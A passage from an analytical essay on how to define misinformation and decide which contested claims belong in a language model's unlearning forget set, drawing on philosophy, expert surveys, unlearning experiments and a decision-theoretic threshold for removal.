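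This reply is less convincing when the subject is already under discussion. A journalist might accurately report a careful trial that, by bad luck, found no benefit from a drug that works. The report is relevant, honest and based on the best evidence available, but it lowers the probability of a true claim, so it counts as disinformation under Simion's formula, even though nobody could have known this when it appeared. Simion's example does show that true statements can leave people less informed, but her formula doesn't distinguish a misleading report from an honest report of unlucky evidence.

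Her account also makes the label depend on the conversation. She gives the example of a true statistic that 99% of the black people at a certain club are staff. This is information in itself, but becomes disinformation when the listener is wondering whether to hand a coat to a particular black man, because it suggests that he works there.

Other philosophers have built on this account. *What's Going On?* (2025) argues that disinformation often exploits a lack of understanding, and that deferring to experts does not reliably protect people when others systematically imitate expertise. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026) combine Simion's account with Don Fallis's, which defines disinformation as content whose function is to mislead. Kate Starbird, who studies election rumours, objects to judging pieces of content separately. "Disinformation is not a piece of content. It's a strategy," she told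 the Pulitzer Center, because a campaign can work by amplifying selected true stories.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to the vaccine headline, the advice on masks and three other cases. The last column uses the strict version, in which content must be false as well as harmful.

| Case | False | Misleading | Contrary to the best evidence | False and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
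| Accurate report of a death after vaccination | No | Yes, for many readers of the headline | Unclear | No |
| "Masks don't protect the public" (February 2020) | Yes, on later evidence | Yes, on later evidence | No in February, yes by May | Probably |
| *The Onion* names Kim Jong-Un the sexiest man alive | Yes, taken literally | Only if readers miss the joke | Hardly applies | No |
| "The vaccine will end the pandemic by July", said in January | Unknown until July | Yes, if the confidence is unjustified | Yes, if experts think it very unlikely | Unknown until July |
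| "Most of the discarded ballots were for Trump" | No | Yes | No | No |

The headline is marked unclear in the third column because it suggests a cause without stating one. A medical examiner later found too little evidence to confirm or rule out that the vaccine had contributed to the death. The suggestion was therefore unsupported, but not contrary to the evidence.

Whether the advice against wearing masks counts as misinformation depends on the date. Surgeon General Adams changed his position in April 2020 along with the CDC, but people were still sharing his old comments in May, as Snopes reported in *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* (2020). By then, those comments were misinformation under the evidence definition. Adams defended the reversal by saying "When we learn better, we do better", according to Axios' *Surgeon general defends reversal on face mask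 policy* (2020). Whether the original advice was harmful is hard to judge, because it was also meant to save scarce masks for hospitals.

In 2012, the satirical website *The Onion* published a joke story about Kim. The online edition of *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, took it seriously and republished it with 55 pages of photographs. Both versions contained the same claim, but *The Onion* only pretended to assert it. A definition of misinformation that covers only false assertions would therefore exclude *The Onion*'s story and include the *People's Daily* version. However, the review *Online COVID-19 Misinformation and Infodemic Governance During the Peak Pandemic Period* lists satire as a possible source of "innocuous misinformation".

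A prediction can be unjustified before anyone knows whether it is false. Someone who gives a 70% chance that the pandemic will end by July has not necessarily made a mistake if it continues. But calling that outcome certain on the same evidence is an overstatement, whether or not the pandemic ends by then. The definitions based on misleadingness and evidence can cover this overstatement even if the prediction comes true, but the two that require falsity cannot.

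According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election had a headline saying that military ballots found in the trash were mostly votes for Trump. The headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. Including those two numbers would have made it much less alarming.

### What experts mean by the word

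Altay and colleagues surveyed 150 academics who had worked on misinformation, contacting them between December 2022 and January 2023. They asked, "Which of the following do you think best describes the term 'misinformation'?" and offered the six answers below (Altay et al., *Materials appendix*, 2023).

| Definition | All experts | Quantitative researchers | Qualitative researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
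| False and misleading information | 43% | 50% | 33% |
| False and misleading information spread unintentionally | 30% | 25% | 41% |
| False information | 11% | 15% | 0% |
| Misleading information | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| Misleading information spread unintentionally | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| False information spread unintentionally | 5% | 4% | 6% |

Only 16% of the experts chose a definition limited to false information. The experts disagreed more about intent. About 40% chose an answer containing the word "unintentionally", but the share was 57% among qualitative researchers and 30% among quantitative ones.

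The survey's most popular answer, "false and misleading information", could mean information that is either false or misleading, or only information that is both. Altay and colleagues read it in the broader sense, and Roozenbeek and van der Linden cite the result to support their own definition, "false or misleading". On the narrower reading, the vaccine headline is not misinformation because it isn't false. The survey offered no answer with "or", so we can't tell how many experts meant each. It also offered no answer that mentioned evidence, consensus or harm, so it doesn't measure support for two of the four definitions.

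A later question was less ambiguous. It asked, "To what extent do you agree that the following are examples of misinformation?", with seven answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most experts agreed about pseudoscience (85%), conspiracy theories (79%), lies (75%) and deepfakes (73%), and 77% disagreed that satire was an example. The figure for lies seems low, but someone who thinks misinformation has to be unintentional would exclude lies, and qualitative researchers, who more often held that view, were also less likely to include them. Some other kinds of content divided the disciplines:

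| Share who call it misinformation | Psychologists | Social scientists | Political scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 72% | 51% | 36% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 64% | 49% | 23% |
| Clickbait headlines | 54% | 57% | 22% |

A panel of psychologists might therefore choose a very different forget set than a panel of political scientists would. Altay and colleagues caution that some of these differences may come from how respondents understood the terms, since the survey didn't define words such as "hyperpartisan". Most respondents worked in the Global North.

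### How much misinformation there is

Estimates of misinformation's prevalence vary greatly with the definition. A 2020 study that counted only fabricated stories imitating real news estimated that they made up 0.15% of the average American's daily media diet, according to the Pulitzer Center.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand compared a narrow category with a broad one, using the same 13,206 links about vaccines that Facebook users saw in the first three months of 2021. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%, while the *Tribune* article alone received more than six times as many. Adding that article to the flagged links would raise their share to more than 2%.

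Stories that implied vaccines were harmful, but that fact-checkers had not flagged, received hundreds of millions of views. If all of them counted as misinformation, misinformation's share of views would be at least 7%. That count would be too high, because the researchers selected these stories for casting doubt on vaccines, and some of them may have been fair. The 0.3% share for flagged stories is also partly a result of Facebook limiting the spread of flagged links.

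Unflagged stories also had a larger predicted effect on vaccination than flagged ones. The researchers showed people headlines from 130 stories, measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated, and used the results to predict the effect of all 13,206 links. Flagged links lowered intentions more per view, but so few people saw them that their predicted effect was a drop of 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 2.28 points for the unflagged stories. Allen estimates that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated without the unflagged stories, though she calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. It is based on predicted intentions rather than observed vaccinations.

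Zeng and Brennen (2023), in *Misinformation*, warn that without comparable definitions, researchers can easily underestimate or exaggerate the problem. Someone could cite the same study to call misinformation rare (the 0.3%) or a major cause of vaccine hesitancy (the 2.28 points), but the two figures describe different content.

### Whether the concept is fit for policy

Critics argue that the word "misinformation" is too vague to base rules on. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, places information on a spectrum from provably true to provably false. Much incomplete, one-sided or unresolved material falls between the two, and which omissions matter is largely a matter of opinion. Nearly every news article and conversation leaves something out, so under a broad definition "most human communication could be classified as misinformation".

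Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) make a similar criticism of researchers in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*. They argue that the field has no reliable method for telling true claims from false ones and often works on the principle of "I know it when I see it". Relying on fact-checkers or scientific consensus doesn't solve this, since both can be wrong. Suppose a study finds that some factor predicts belief in misinformation. Without a sound method for identifying falsehoods, they say, one could replace "misinformation" with "ideas the researchers find objectionable" and the finding would be equally valid.

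Martin (2026) makes a related complaint in *What's wrong with misinformation?*, where he says that several studies of COVID misinformation rest on the unquestioned assumption that the researchers know the truth. Winsberg, in *Misinformation Mistakes*, objects to grouping claims with very different evidence behind them into a package that people must accept or reject whole. For example, someone who doubts that school closures were justified may find that opinion listed beside the claim about microchips.

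Mistaken labels are more serious when they have the force of law. Quillette points out that the idea of a laboratory origin for COVID was taboo at the height of the pandemic, while many scientists now think it worth investigating. Altay and colleagues, who support research on misinformation, warn that policymakers could also use loose definitions to silence opponents. Roozenbeek and van der Linden recall a public relations executive who told them that "what counts as disinformation depends on who your client is". *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?* (2023) lists damage to the norms of liberal democracy among the harms of fighting misinformation.

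Some of these arguments go too far. Uscinski and colleagues, for example, write that nobody would believe an unambiguously false claim, because its falseness would be apparent to everyone. But even a claim that is easy to check can fool people who don't check it. Bixonimania reached a medical journal although its own papers admitted the hoax.

Defenders reply that a category with a vague boundary can still have clear cases. Roozenbeek and van der Linden accept that the boundary of misinformation is partly subjective, but hold that people can act on unambiguous examples without a definition that satisfies everyone. The Cato Institute agrees that such examples exist, and its own list of provably false claims includes a flat Earth and microchips in vaccines.

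The disagreement is therefore mostly about content that is not plainly false. An essay in Scientific American argues that researchers who study only obvious falsehoods avoid criticism but miss most of the problem, and Allen's figures support this. But researchers disagree about whether to call the best-known case, the *Tribune* story, misinformation. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who has long studied misinformation, told the Pulitzer Center that he doesn't think the label is useful for that story.

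Uscinski and colleagues criticised an earlier version of the psychologists' consensus statement for looking for "evidence of manipulation", and said that researchers should demonstrate that content misleads people instead of assuming it. The October 2025 version keeps the test and cites estimates of how much the *Tribune* headline harmed attitudes to vaccination. These estimates only partly answer the criticism, because a reader who learned that the CDC was investigating a death and decided to wait for the result would be less willing to get vaccinated but would not believe anything false.

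Some defenders also question the critics' motives. Nieman Lab's *How big a threat does misinformation pose to democracy?* (2023) quotes researchers who say that one side of politics seems more threatened by research on misinformation than by misinformation itself. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the definition is sound.

The defenders' two main arguments support different policies. The existence of clear cases justifies acting on plain falsehoods, but not on misleading content such as the *Tribune* headline, whose status is unclear. The defenders' reason for acting on that content is its wide reach. It is therefore safer to use a narrow definition for removing content and a broad one for milder measures, such as adding context.

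The two sides are closer on how to do the research. *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024) asks researchers to specify which kind of misinformation they studied and why they consider it misleading. Uscinski and colleagues want more specific descriptions, such as "disputed by fact-checkers" or "defies a scientific consensus". A developer could describe each entry in a forget set the same way.

### What each definition would put in the forget set

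If misinformation is false content, the forget set should contain false claims, each asserted in many wordings. Someone has to establish that each claim is false. The *Tribune* article and the ballot story can stay in the training data. Satire can stay too, as long as whoever builds the set separates jokes from assertions.

Misleading truths are much harder to handle because every sentence may be accurate. If the *Tribune* headline were in the forget set, gradient ascent would make a true report of a death less likely. The developer would have to write out what readers wrongly infer, such as "the vaccine killed the doctor", and put that in the forget set and the accurate report in the retain set. This requires evidence of what readers infer. The medical examiner neither confirmed nor ruled out the inference, so the model should lose its confidence in the claim without learning to deny it.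 It would often be simpler to train the model to supply the missing context, such as how many deaths to expect among that many people in any two weeks.

A definition of misinformation based on the best evidence requires a date and a named authority for every entry in the forget set. A developer who followed the CDC in March 2020 could have added "masks protect the public" to that set, and would have had to restore the claim a month later. Developers who use this definition should keep a copy of the model from before each round of unlearning and review the entries whenever official advice changes.

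If a claim had to be harmful as well as false to count as misinformation, the forget set would be smaller, which should put less true knowledge at risk. The developer would need to estimate how much harm each claim does when a chatbot repeats it, and should compare this with the damage that unlearning may do to nearby knowledge. A false cure for cancer would probably qualify, unlike a false release date for a film.

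The intent behind a claim makes no difference to unlearning, because a liar and a sincere believer can post the same sentence. Evidence of a coordinated campaign can help a developer find documents to examine, but each claim in them still has to meet the developer's definition of misinformation.

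## Contested claims and misleading narratives

Whichever definition of misinformation a developer adopts, it will be hard to apply to claims on which informed people disagree. They may disagree about several things:

| What people disagree about | Example | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Did the virus that causes COVID-19 escape from a laboratory? | Samples or records that investigators don't have |
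| Causes | How far did NATO's expansion contribute to Russia's invasion of Ukraine? | Evidence about Russia's decision, though nobody can rerun history without NATO |
| Values | Were school closures during the pandemic worth the harm to children? | Data on infections and learning, plus agreement on how to weigh them |
| Definitions | Is a virus "man-made" if scientists found it in a cave and grew it in a laboratory? | Agreement on what the word covers |

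Many disputes belong in more than one row. People who argue about what caused a war, for example, are often also arguing about who is to blame, which is partly a question of values.

*Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) describes how Robert Dearden, a philosopher of education, ranked disputes by how hard they are to resolve. The easiest are those that only lack evidence. Disputes are harder to resolve when people weigh the same considerations differently, harder still when they disagree about which considerations are relevant, and hardest when they start from different worldviews. A developer can wait for more evidence about a virus, but evidence can't settle how much a year of schooling is worth.

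### Deciding when a question is open

Teachers have a similar problem, because they must decide which questions to teach with an answer and which to leave open. The philosopher Michael Hand calls these directive and nondirective teaching. A directive teacher guides pupils toward the correct answer, while a nondirective teacher presents different answers as impartially as possible. In *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?* (2025), Hand states a rule for choosing between them, which he takes from Dearden. Under this epistemic criterion, a question is open if people can hold opposing views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". It has several rivals:

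| Criterion | A question is open if |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | People actually disagree about it |
| Political | It is a moral question that the public values of a liberal democracy don't settle |
| Political authenticity | It is live in politics, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms |
| Epistemic | People can reasonably hold opposing views |
| Theoretic | Experts disagree, and the question matters in students' lives |

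Dearden rejected the behavioural criterion because it would make even the shape of the Earth controversial. Anders and Shudak rejected the political criterion because public values change. Divorce was once seen as clearly wrong, then as controversial, and later came to be seen as clearly acceptable.

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy defend political authenticity and hold that it overrides the epistemic criterion when the two conflict. Their position protects pupils from teachers who take sides in an ongoing political dispute, but it allows a party to reopen a settled question just by campaigning on it. In *Revisited* (2026), Hand surveys the objections to the epistemic criterion since 2008 and still defends it. *Demokratieerziehung und die Kontroverse über Kontroversitätsgebote*, a German article on the same debate, concludes that both criteria need revising.

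Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, rejects Hand's two arguments for the epistemic criterion. The first is that a teacher who leaves a settled question open teaches pupils that evidence doesn't determine what to believe. Tillson replies that pupils may just think the teacher wants them to work out the answer. The second is that a teacher can make pupils believe an unsettled claim only by non-rational means, which is indoctrination. Tillson replies that a teacher can give good reasons for a view that other people may still reasonably reject.

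Tillson applies the criterion only to "momentous" propositions, where being wrong is harmful, such as the claim that smoking causes cancer. He also suggests that teachers should wait for expert consensus before teaching a claim as true, since most of their authority comes from experts. The same applies to AI developers, who have rarely done the research behind the claims they judge.

Anders and Shudak rely on experts even more directly. They point out that a few specialists once disputed what everyone else took for granted about the solar system and the continents. They argue that disagreement among experts should therefore count for more than public opinion. This standard is easier to apply than a test of reasonableness, but someone still has to choose the experts. They suggest distrusting experts who adopt an assumption only to reach the conclusion they want.

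Unlearning differs from both directive and nondirective teaching. A nondirective teacher would present several answers to an open question, whereas removing one answer steers users toward the others. A directive teacher would explain why a false answer is wrong, which unlearning doesn't do. The epistemic criterion is therefore a reason to leave open claims out of the forget set, but it doesn't justify adding settled falsehoods. Tillson's reply about indoctrination doesn't help the developer either, because gradient ascent makes the model less likely to produce a claim without giving anyone a reason to doubt it.

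### The origin of COVID-19

On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that said COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a company page with later additions, listed this among several "debunked" claims and said Facebook had consulted the World Health Organization. Pages and accounts that kept sharing such claims risked removal. On 26 May, Facebook announced that it would no longer remove the claim, "in light of ongoing investigations" into the origin of the virus. The announcement did not lift the ban on the other claims on the February list, such as that vaccines cause autism.

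Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) reported that Facebook lifted the ban as President Biden ordered aides to look into the virus's origin. Morris (2021), in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made*, noted that questions about the origin had become more prominent in the previous week. Facebook's announcement mentioned no new discovery. Officials' attitudes seem to have changed more than the evidence did, which suggests that Facebook had been relying more on authority than on its own assessment of the evidence.

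The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) calls a laboratory leak the "true origins" of COVID-19. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the release of diaries by Anthony Fauci, a former US chief medical adviser, revived the debate over the virus's origin in July 2026. The White House then accused Fauci of promoting a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, according to *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (Times of Oman, 2026).

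Here is how four of the criteria would classify this question and two others:

| Criterion | Did the virus leak from a laboratory? | Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? | Were school closures worth the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Open | Open | Open |
| Political authenticity | Open | Open wherever politicians campaign on it | Open |
| Epistemic | Open | Closed | Open |
| Theoretic | Open while relevant experts disagree | Closed | Open |

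The behavioural criterion doesn't distinguish between the three questions, so it would leave almost nothing in the forget set. A rule of following official bodies would put too much in it. A developer using that rule could have removed the claim that the virus was man-made in February 2021, and could follow the White House today and remove the claim that it had a natural origin. The epistemic criterion would keep both claims out of the forget set.

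Facebook's ban on claims that the virus was man-made did not, as worded, cover the claim that a natural virus had leaked from a laboratory. This distinction would be hard to preserve in a language model. "Scientists made the virus in a Wuhan laboratory" and "The virus escaped from a Wuhan laboratory" share most of their words, so unlearning the first sentence would probably make the second less likely too.

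### Unlearning a geopolitical narrative

A misleading explanation of a war can consist largely of true statements. A narrative frame is a recurring account of who caused an event and who is to blame. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tested whether unlearning can make models stop presenting two such frames as credible. In one, NATO's expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine, so Russia bears less responsibility. In the other, the United States exploits Taiwan and is likely to abandon it.

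They tested four models of roughly 12 billion parameters: Lapa, Gemma, Qwen and TAIDE-Gemma. Depending on the model, the questions were in English, Ukrainian, and Chinese in Simplified or Traditional characters. Their test, LENS, has four levels of prompt:

| Level | What the prompt does | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Asks for the narrative directly | Why did NATO's expansion force Russia to invade? |
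| L1 | Attributes it to other people | Some commentators say this. What is their reasoning? |
| L2 | Sets it beside a rival explanation | Compare this with the view that Russia chose to invade. |
| L3 | Hides the names | Alliance A expands toward B, and B attacks C. What is the causal account? |

Makovska and Fletcher built the forget set from the models' own answers. They asked each model the L0 questions, and one person selected the answers that gave the narrative the most credence. They then applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, or gradient ascent with extra terms to preserve other behaviour. None of the methods included a better account of the war to replace the narrative.

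They saved each model every 10 steps, up to step 260, because early versions still repeated the narrative and late ones often wrote broken text. To choose among the versions, they used a score that rewards suppression and penalizes unusable answers. If *B* answers repeated the narrative before unlearning, *A* usable answers repeat it afterwards, and *D* of *N* answers are now unusable, then

$$s = \frac{\max(B-A,\,0)}{\max(B,\,1)}, \qquad g = \frac{D}{N}, \qquad \text{score} = s\,(1-g)^2$$

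In the worked example, 40 of 50 answers repeat the narrative before unlearning. After unlearning, 10 repeat it and 5 are unusable, so *s* is 0.75, *g* is 0.10, and the score is 0.75 × 0.81 = 0.608.

The next table pools the selected versions across models and languages. The "before" and "after" columns are derived from the decreases that Makovska and Fletcher report.

| Narrative and level | Repeated it before | Repeated it after | Relative fall | Unusable after |
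|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, direct (L0) | 66% | 17% | 74% | 13.6% |
| NATO, attributed (L1) | 69% | 23% | 66% | 12.4% |
| NATO, comparison (L2) | 44% | 13% | 70% | 8.1% |
| Taiwan, direct (L0) | 57% | 13% | 77% | 3.5% |
| Taiwan, attributed (L1) | 55% | 18% | 68% | 1.5% |
| Taiwan, comparison (L2) | 29% | 12% | 58% | 2.0% |

The forget sets contained only answers to direct questions, so the suppression seen on the other two kinds of prompt must have spread from those. When the researchers compared the methods one at a time, the drop on direct questions was smaller, between 53% and 69%.

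These averages also hide some complete failures. When Qwen unlearned the Taiwan narrative in Simplified Chinese, the number of answers repeating it fell from 45 out of 150 to between 0 and 4, depending on the method. In separate runs in Traditional Chinese, the number rose from 64 to between 88 and 103 with all four methods. The researchers had chosen each version based on only 15 answers, probably too few to reveal the problem.

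### Damage that the score leaves out

The score does not measure damage to other knowledge, so Makovska and Fletcher also checked how well the models predicted a fixed set of retained answers. They used perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable under the model. The original models had perplexities below 2. Four of the English results were:

| Model and narrative | Score | Perplexity on retained answers |
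|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Taiwan | 0.98 | 1.7 |
| Qwen, NATO | 0.87 | 1.4 |
| Lapa, NATO | 0.93 | 153 |
| TAIDE-Gemma, Taiwan | 1.00 | 220 |

TAIDE-Gemma got a perfect score even though it had become very poor at predicting ordinary answers, with its perplexity on the retained answers rising from about 2 to 220. The damage barely showed on general benchmarks, with MMLU accuracy falling by only about one percentage point. A model could have high perplexity and still give good answers if it worded them differently from the fixed retained text, but an increase this large is hard to ignore.

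For the prompts without names, Makovska and Fletcher counted how often a model supplied the real countries and repeated the narrative about them. Out of 27,720 answers, the count rose from 0 to 43 for the NATO narrative and from 40 to 68 for the Taiwan narrative. Even the highest of these rates is about one answer in 400. The increase suggests that unlearning left some of the association between the abstract story and the real countries in place. But it is weak evidence of harm, because an informed person might also think of NATO when asked about an alliance expanding toward a rival.

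### When several causes count as one narrative

The results depend heavily on what counts as repeating a narrative. Makovska and Fletcher's annotator sorted 381 answers to direct questions into three groups. Another program then labelled answers automatically, by judging whether each one implied a short statement endorsing the narrative. Its published error rates imply these counts:

| The annotator's judgement | Answers | Labelled by the program as repeating the narrative |
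|---|---|---|
| Gives the narrative dominant or equal credence | 257 | 194 |
| Mentions it as one possible explanation | 90 | 56 |
| Rejects it | 34 | 12 |

The program therefore counted more than half of the answers that merely mentioned the narrative, and about a third of those that rejected it. Makovska and Fletcher call these labels noisy and also read examples by hand. But the suppression rates come from the program, so part of the measured success may come from models that no longer mention the narrative at all.

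The annotator's rule is also open to question. An answer that listed several causes went into the forget set if it presented NATO's expansion as being as credible as the others. Before unlearning, Lapa attributed the war to several factors, including Russia's wish to restore its influence and prevent NATO's expansion. After unlearning, it mentioned only Russia's desire to control Ukraine and its denial of Ukrainian sovereignty. When asked to compare the explanations blaming Russia and NATO, Lapa originally gave both some weight, but after unlearning it answered that Russia chose escalation and that NATO had not caused the conflict.

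The rule has some justification. The direct questions presuppose that Russia had no choice, and most of the original answers accepted that premise. Giving propaganda equal credence can also mislead people, as in Simion's example of the village journalist.

However, the rule treats several different statements alike. The claim that NATO forced Russia to invade implies that Russia had no choice. But someone can say that NATO's expansion was one of several causes and still hold Russia fully responsible, just as someone can explain what provoked an assault and still blame the attacker. Russian leaders are also on record giving NATO as a reason. Historians often argue about the relative importance of causes, and a model trained under this rule would learn to give NATO's expansion less weight whatever the evidence. The Taiwan narrative adds a prediction about what the United States will do, which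 nobody can check yet.

A good answer to an attributed prompt, such as "What is the logic of their claim?", reports the claim without asserting it, but the program labelled 69% of the original answers about NATO as repeating the narrative. Unlearning sometimes left a model unable to report the narrative. When the researchers asked the unlearned TAIDE-Gemma that had the perfect score to summarize the argument that the United States uses Taiwan for its own interests, it wrote about semiconductors and arms sales instead.

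Unlearning also introduced new errors. When asked directly about NATO, Gemma now answered that Ukraine "wasn't joining, nor planned to". Ukraine had written the goal of NATO membership into its constitution in 2019, although it was not about to join in 2022. Gemma's answer avoids the narrative by denying a true statement that is part of it.

Makovska and Fletcher describe the result of their method as a shift in how models explain events, not as proof that the narrative is gone. They also distinguish suppressing a narrative from teaching truth or neutrality. They write that any real use would need more languages, human review and careful governance, because suppression "can affect legitimate discussion, historical interpretation, or political speech".

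A narrower forget set would reduce that risk. It could contain only answers that deny Russia had a choice, and the retain set could contain attributions, comparisons and answers that list several causes. The researcher would then score causes and responsibility separately.

### A false story without its false number

Tian and Rizoiu separated the parts of a misleading story in their study of Australia's bushfires. On 6 January 2020, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, including cautions, since early November. They had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported the total of 183 as more than 180 arrests for arson, although it also covered other offences.

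The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, and collected 36 answers for each kind of training. After training on the misleading posts, 15 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were responses to questions that did not mention arson.

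Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. Testing the model by searching its answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the arrest claims.

To find out which part of the posts taught the arrest claim, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately. Each row covers 12 answers:

| Number and wording in the training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving exactly 183 |
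|---|---|---|
| 24, charges | 0 | 0 |
| 24, arrests | 7 | 0 |
| 183, charges | 0 | 5 |
| 183, arrests | 8 | 5 |

The model learned the number and the arrest claim separately. A forget set that targeted only the number would leave the claim about arrests in the model. One that targeted whole posts could make the model less likely to produce the true statement that 183 people faced legal action.

Tian and Rizoiu conclude that unlearning can remove the number from a model but leave the story. This is fair for the answers that gave 133 arrests, but less clear for those that gave 13, which is fewer than the 24 people police charged. "Police arrested 24 people for arson" is also much closer to the truth than the original posts. Police can charge people without arresting them, but many readers would not notice the difference. The posts were misleading because they combined a large number with arson,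 and the study scored the two separately.

A further test asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether the reported number exceeded 50 or 100. The true number is 24. As training continued, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Many replies had changed from 183 to 133, which is still far too high. The posts did not account for all the wrong results, because models trained on neutral text also ended with 68, while those trained on corrected posts had 48.

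The false number faded through ordinary further training, not unlearning, so the study can't show how well an unlearning method would work. It does suggest testing such a method by separately scoring the number, the offence and any decision that depends on them. The study also found a simpler remedy for the arrest claim, which was to put the correct legal categories in the prompt. None of the 12 answers from models trained on the misleading posts then asserted arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of charges.

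### How sure to be before removing a claim

A developer who is unsure whether a claim is false can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is false, *B* the benefit of removing it if it is false, and *C* the cost of removing it if it is true. Removal is worthwhile on average if

$$pB - (1-p)\,C > 0, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

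| Cost of removing a true claim | Minimum probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit | 0.50 |
| 4 times the benefit | 0.80 |
| 19 times the benefit | 0.95 |
| 99 times the benefit | 0.99 |

Two people can agree on how likely a claim is to be false and still disagree about removing it, because they differ on how harmful a mistaken removal would be. Suppose that in February 2021 both thought there was a 90% chance that the COVID virus was not man-made. If one thought that wrongly removing the claim that it was man-made would do four times as much harm as rightly removing it would do good, that person should have favoured removal. If the other thought it would do nineteen times as much harm, that person should have opposed removal.

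Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge how much evidence is enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence to accept that a drug is free of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others.

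Someone compiling a forget set can't take Jeffrey's option, since a claim is either in the set or not. But a developer can apply it to the model's answers, for example by training the model to explain that the origin of COVID is unresolved and to describe the evidence on each side.

This alternative also changes the calculation, because *B* should be the benefit of removal compared with the next best measure. If adding context would achieve three quarters of the benefit, removal adds only the remaining quarter, so a ratio of 4 becomes 16 and the minimum probability rises from 0.80 to 0.94.

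The calculation also has to include damage to true knowledge, which occurs whether or not the claim is false. If unlearning removes a fraction *s* of the answers that assert the claim and does damage worth *D*, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C} + \frac{D}{s\,(B+C)}$$

If *C* = 4*B*, *s* = 0.7 and the damage *D* is a tenth of *B*, removal is worthwhile only when the probability that the claim is false is at least 0.83. If *D* reaches 0.7*B*, that minimum rises to 1, so removal isn't worthwhile even for a claim that is certainly false. The knowledge holes that Ko and colleagues found suggest that *D* can be large.

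Mistakes are also harder to reverse in a model than on a social network. Facebook could allow a claim again by changing a rule. A developer would have to retrain the model or return to an older copy, and people who had downloaded the model might never receive the correction. Unlearning a claim should therefore require a higher probability that it is false than deleting posts that make the claim does.

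Even with a strict standard for falsehood, a long list of claims to remove will include many true ones. If a developer removes 1,000 claims, each with a 95% chance of being false, about 50 of them will probably be true.

The formula works only for a claim with a single probability. The bushfire story doesn't have one, because it combines a true statement about legal action with a false one about arson. The developer has to separate the two statements and judge each. Likewise, "man-made", "leaked from a laboratory" and "released on purpose" each need their own probability.

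### Disputes about values

The argument that school closures were not worth the harm depends partly on factual claims, such as how many infections the closures prevented and how much learning children lost. Each of these claims has, at least in principle, a probability of being false. But judging that the harm outweighed the benefit also requires a view about how much each matters.

One might still assign the judgement a probability, since many philosophers think moral claims can be true or false. Hand also applies the epistemic criterion to moral questions. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?*, he argues that moral objections to homosexual acts are rationally indefensible, so teachers should not present the question as open. If he is right, some questions about values are as settled as whether vaccines cause autism, even if many people still dispute them.

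The formula is still unusable because the dispute also affects *B* and *C*. A person who thinks the closures were a grave mistake will see removing that opinion from a widely used chatbot as a serious harm. A person who thinks the closures saved many lives may see it as a benefit. The developer can't calculate the minimum probability without first deciding how bad each mistake would be, which is much of what the two people disagree about.

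Some liberal philosophers would avoid this by limiting what schools promote to what all politically reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, objects that this approach either has absurd consequences or undermines itself. A forget set needs only a more modest rule. A developer can assess each factual premise of a value judgement like any other claim, and leave the judgement itself in the model. If someone opposes school closures because they believe no child ever caught COVID, the false premise could go into the forget set, but the opposition to closures should not.

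## Who decides which claims go into the forget set

Someone has to apply even a modest rule, such as removing settled falsehoods and leaving value judgements alone, to each claim. The unlearning experiments also required these decisions, and the labels they used affect what we can learn from their results about real misinformation.

### Where the experiments got their labels

RESTOR avoids the problem by making its own falsehoods. Rezaei and colleagues replaced values in Wikidata facts with plausible wrong ones, so nobody had to judge whether a claim was false. In one passage, Aaron Burr plays for the Miami Heat. This method assumes that Wikidata is right and that a replacement value isn't also true, as it could be for someone with two occupations. Such errors are probably rare. A bigger limitation is that the benchmark contains no claim that an informed person would defend. Rezaei and colleagues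 say that success in their controlled setting is probably necessary for success in harder cases, but doesn't guarantee it.

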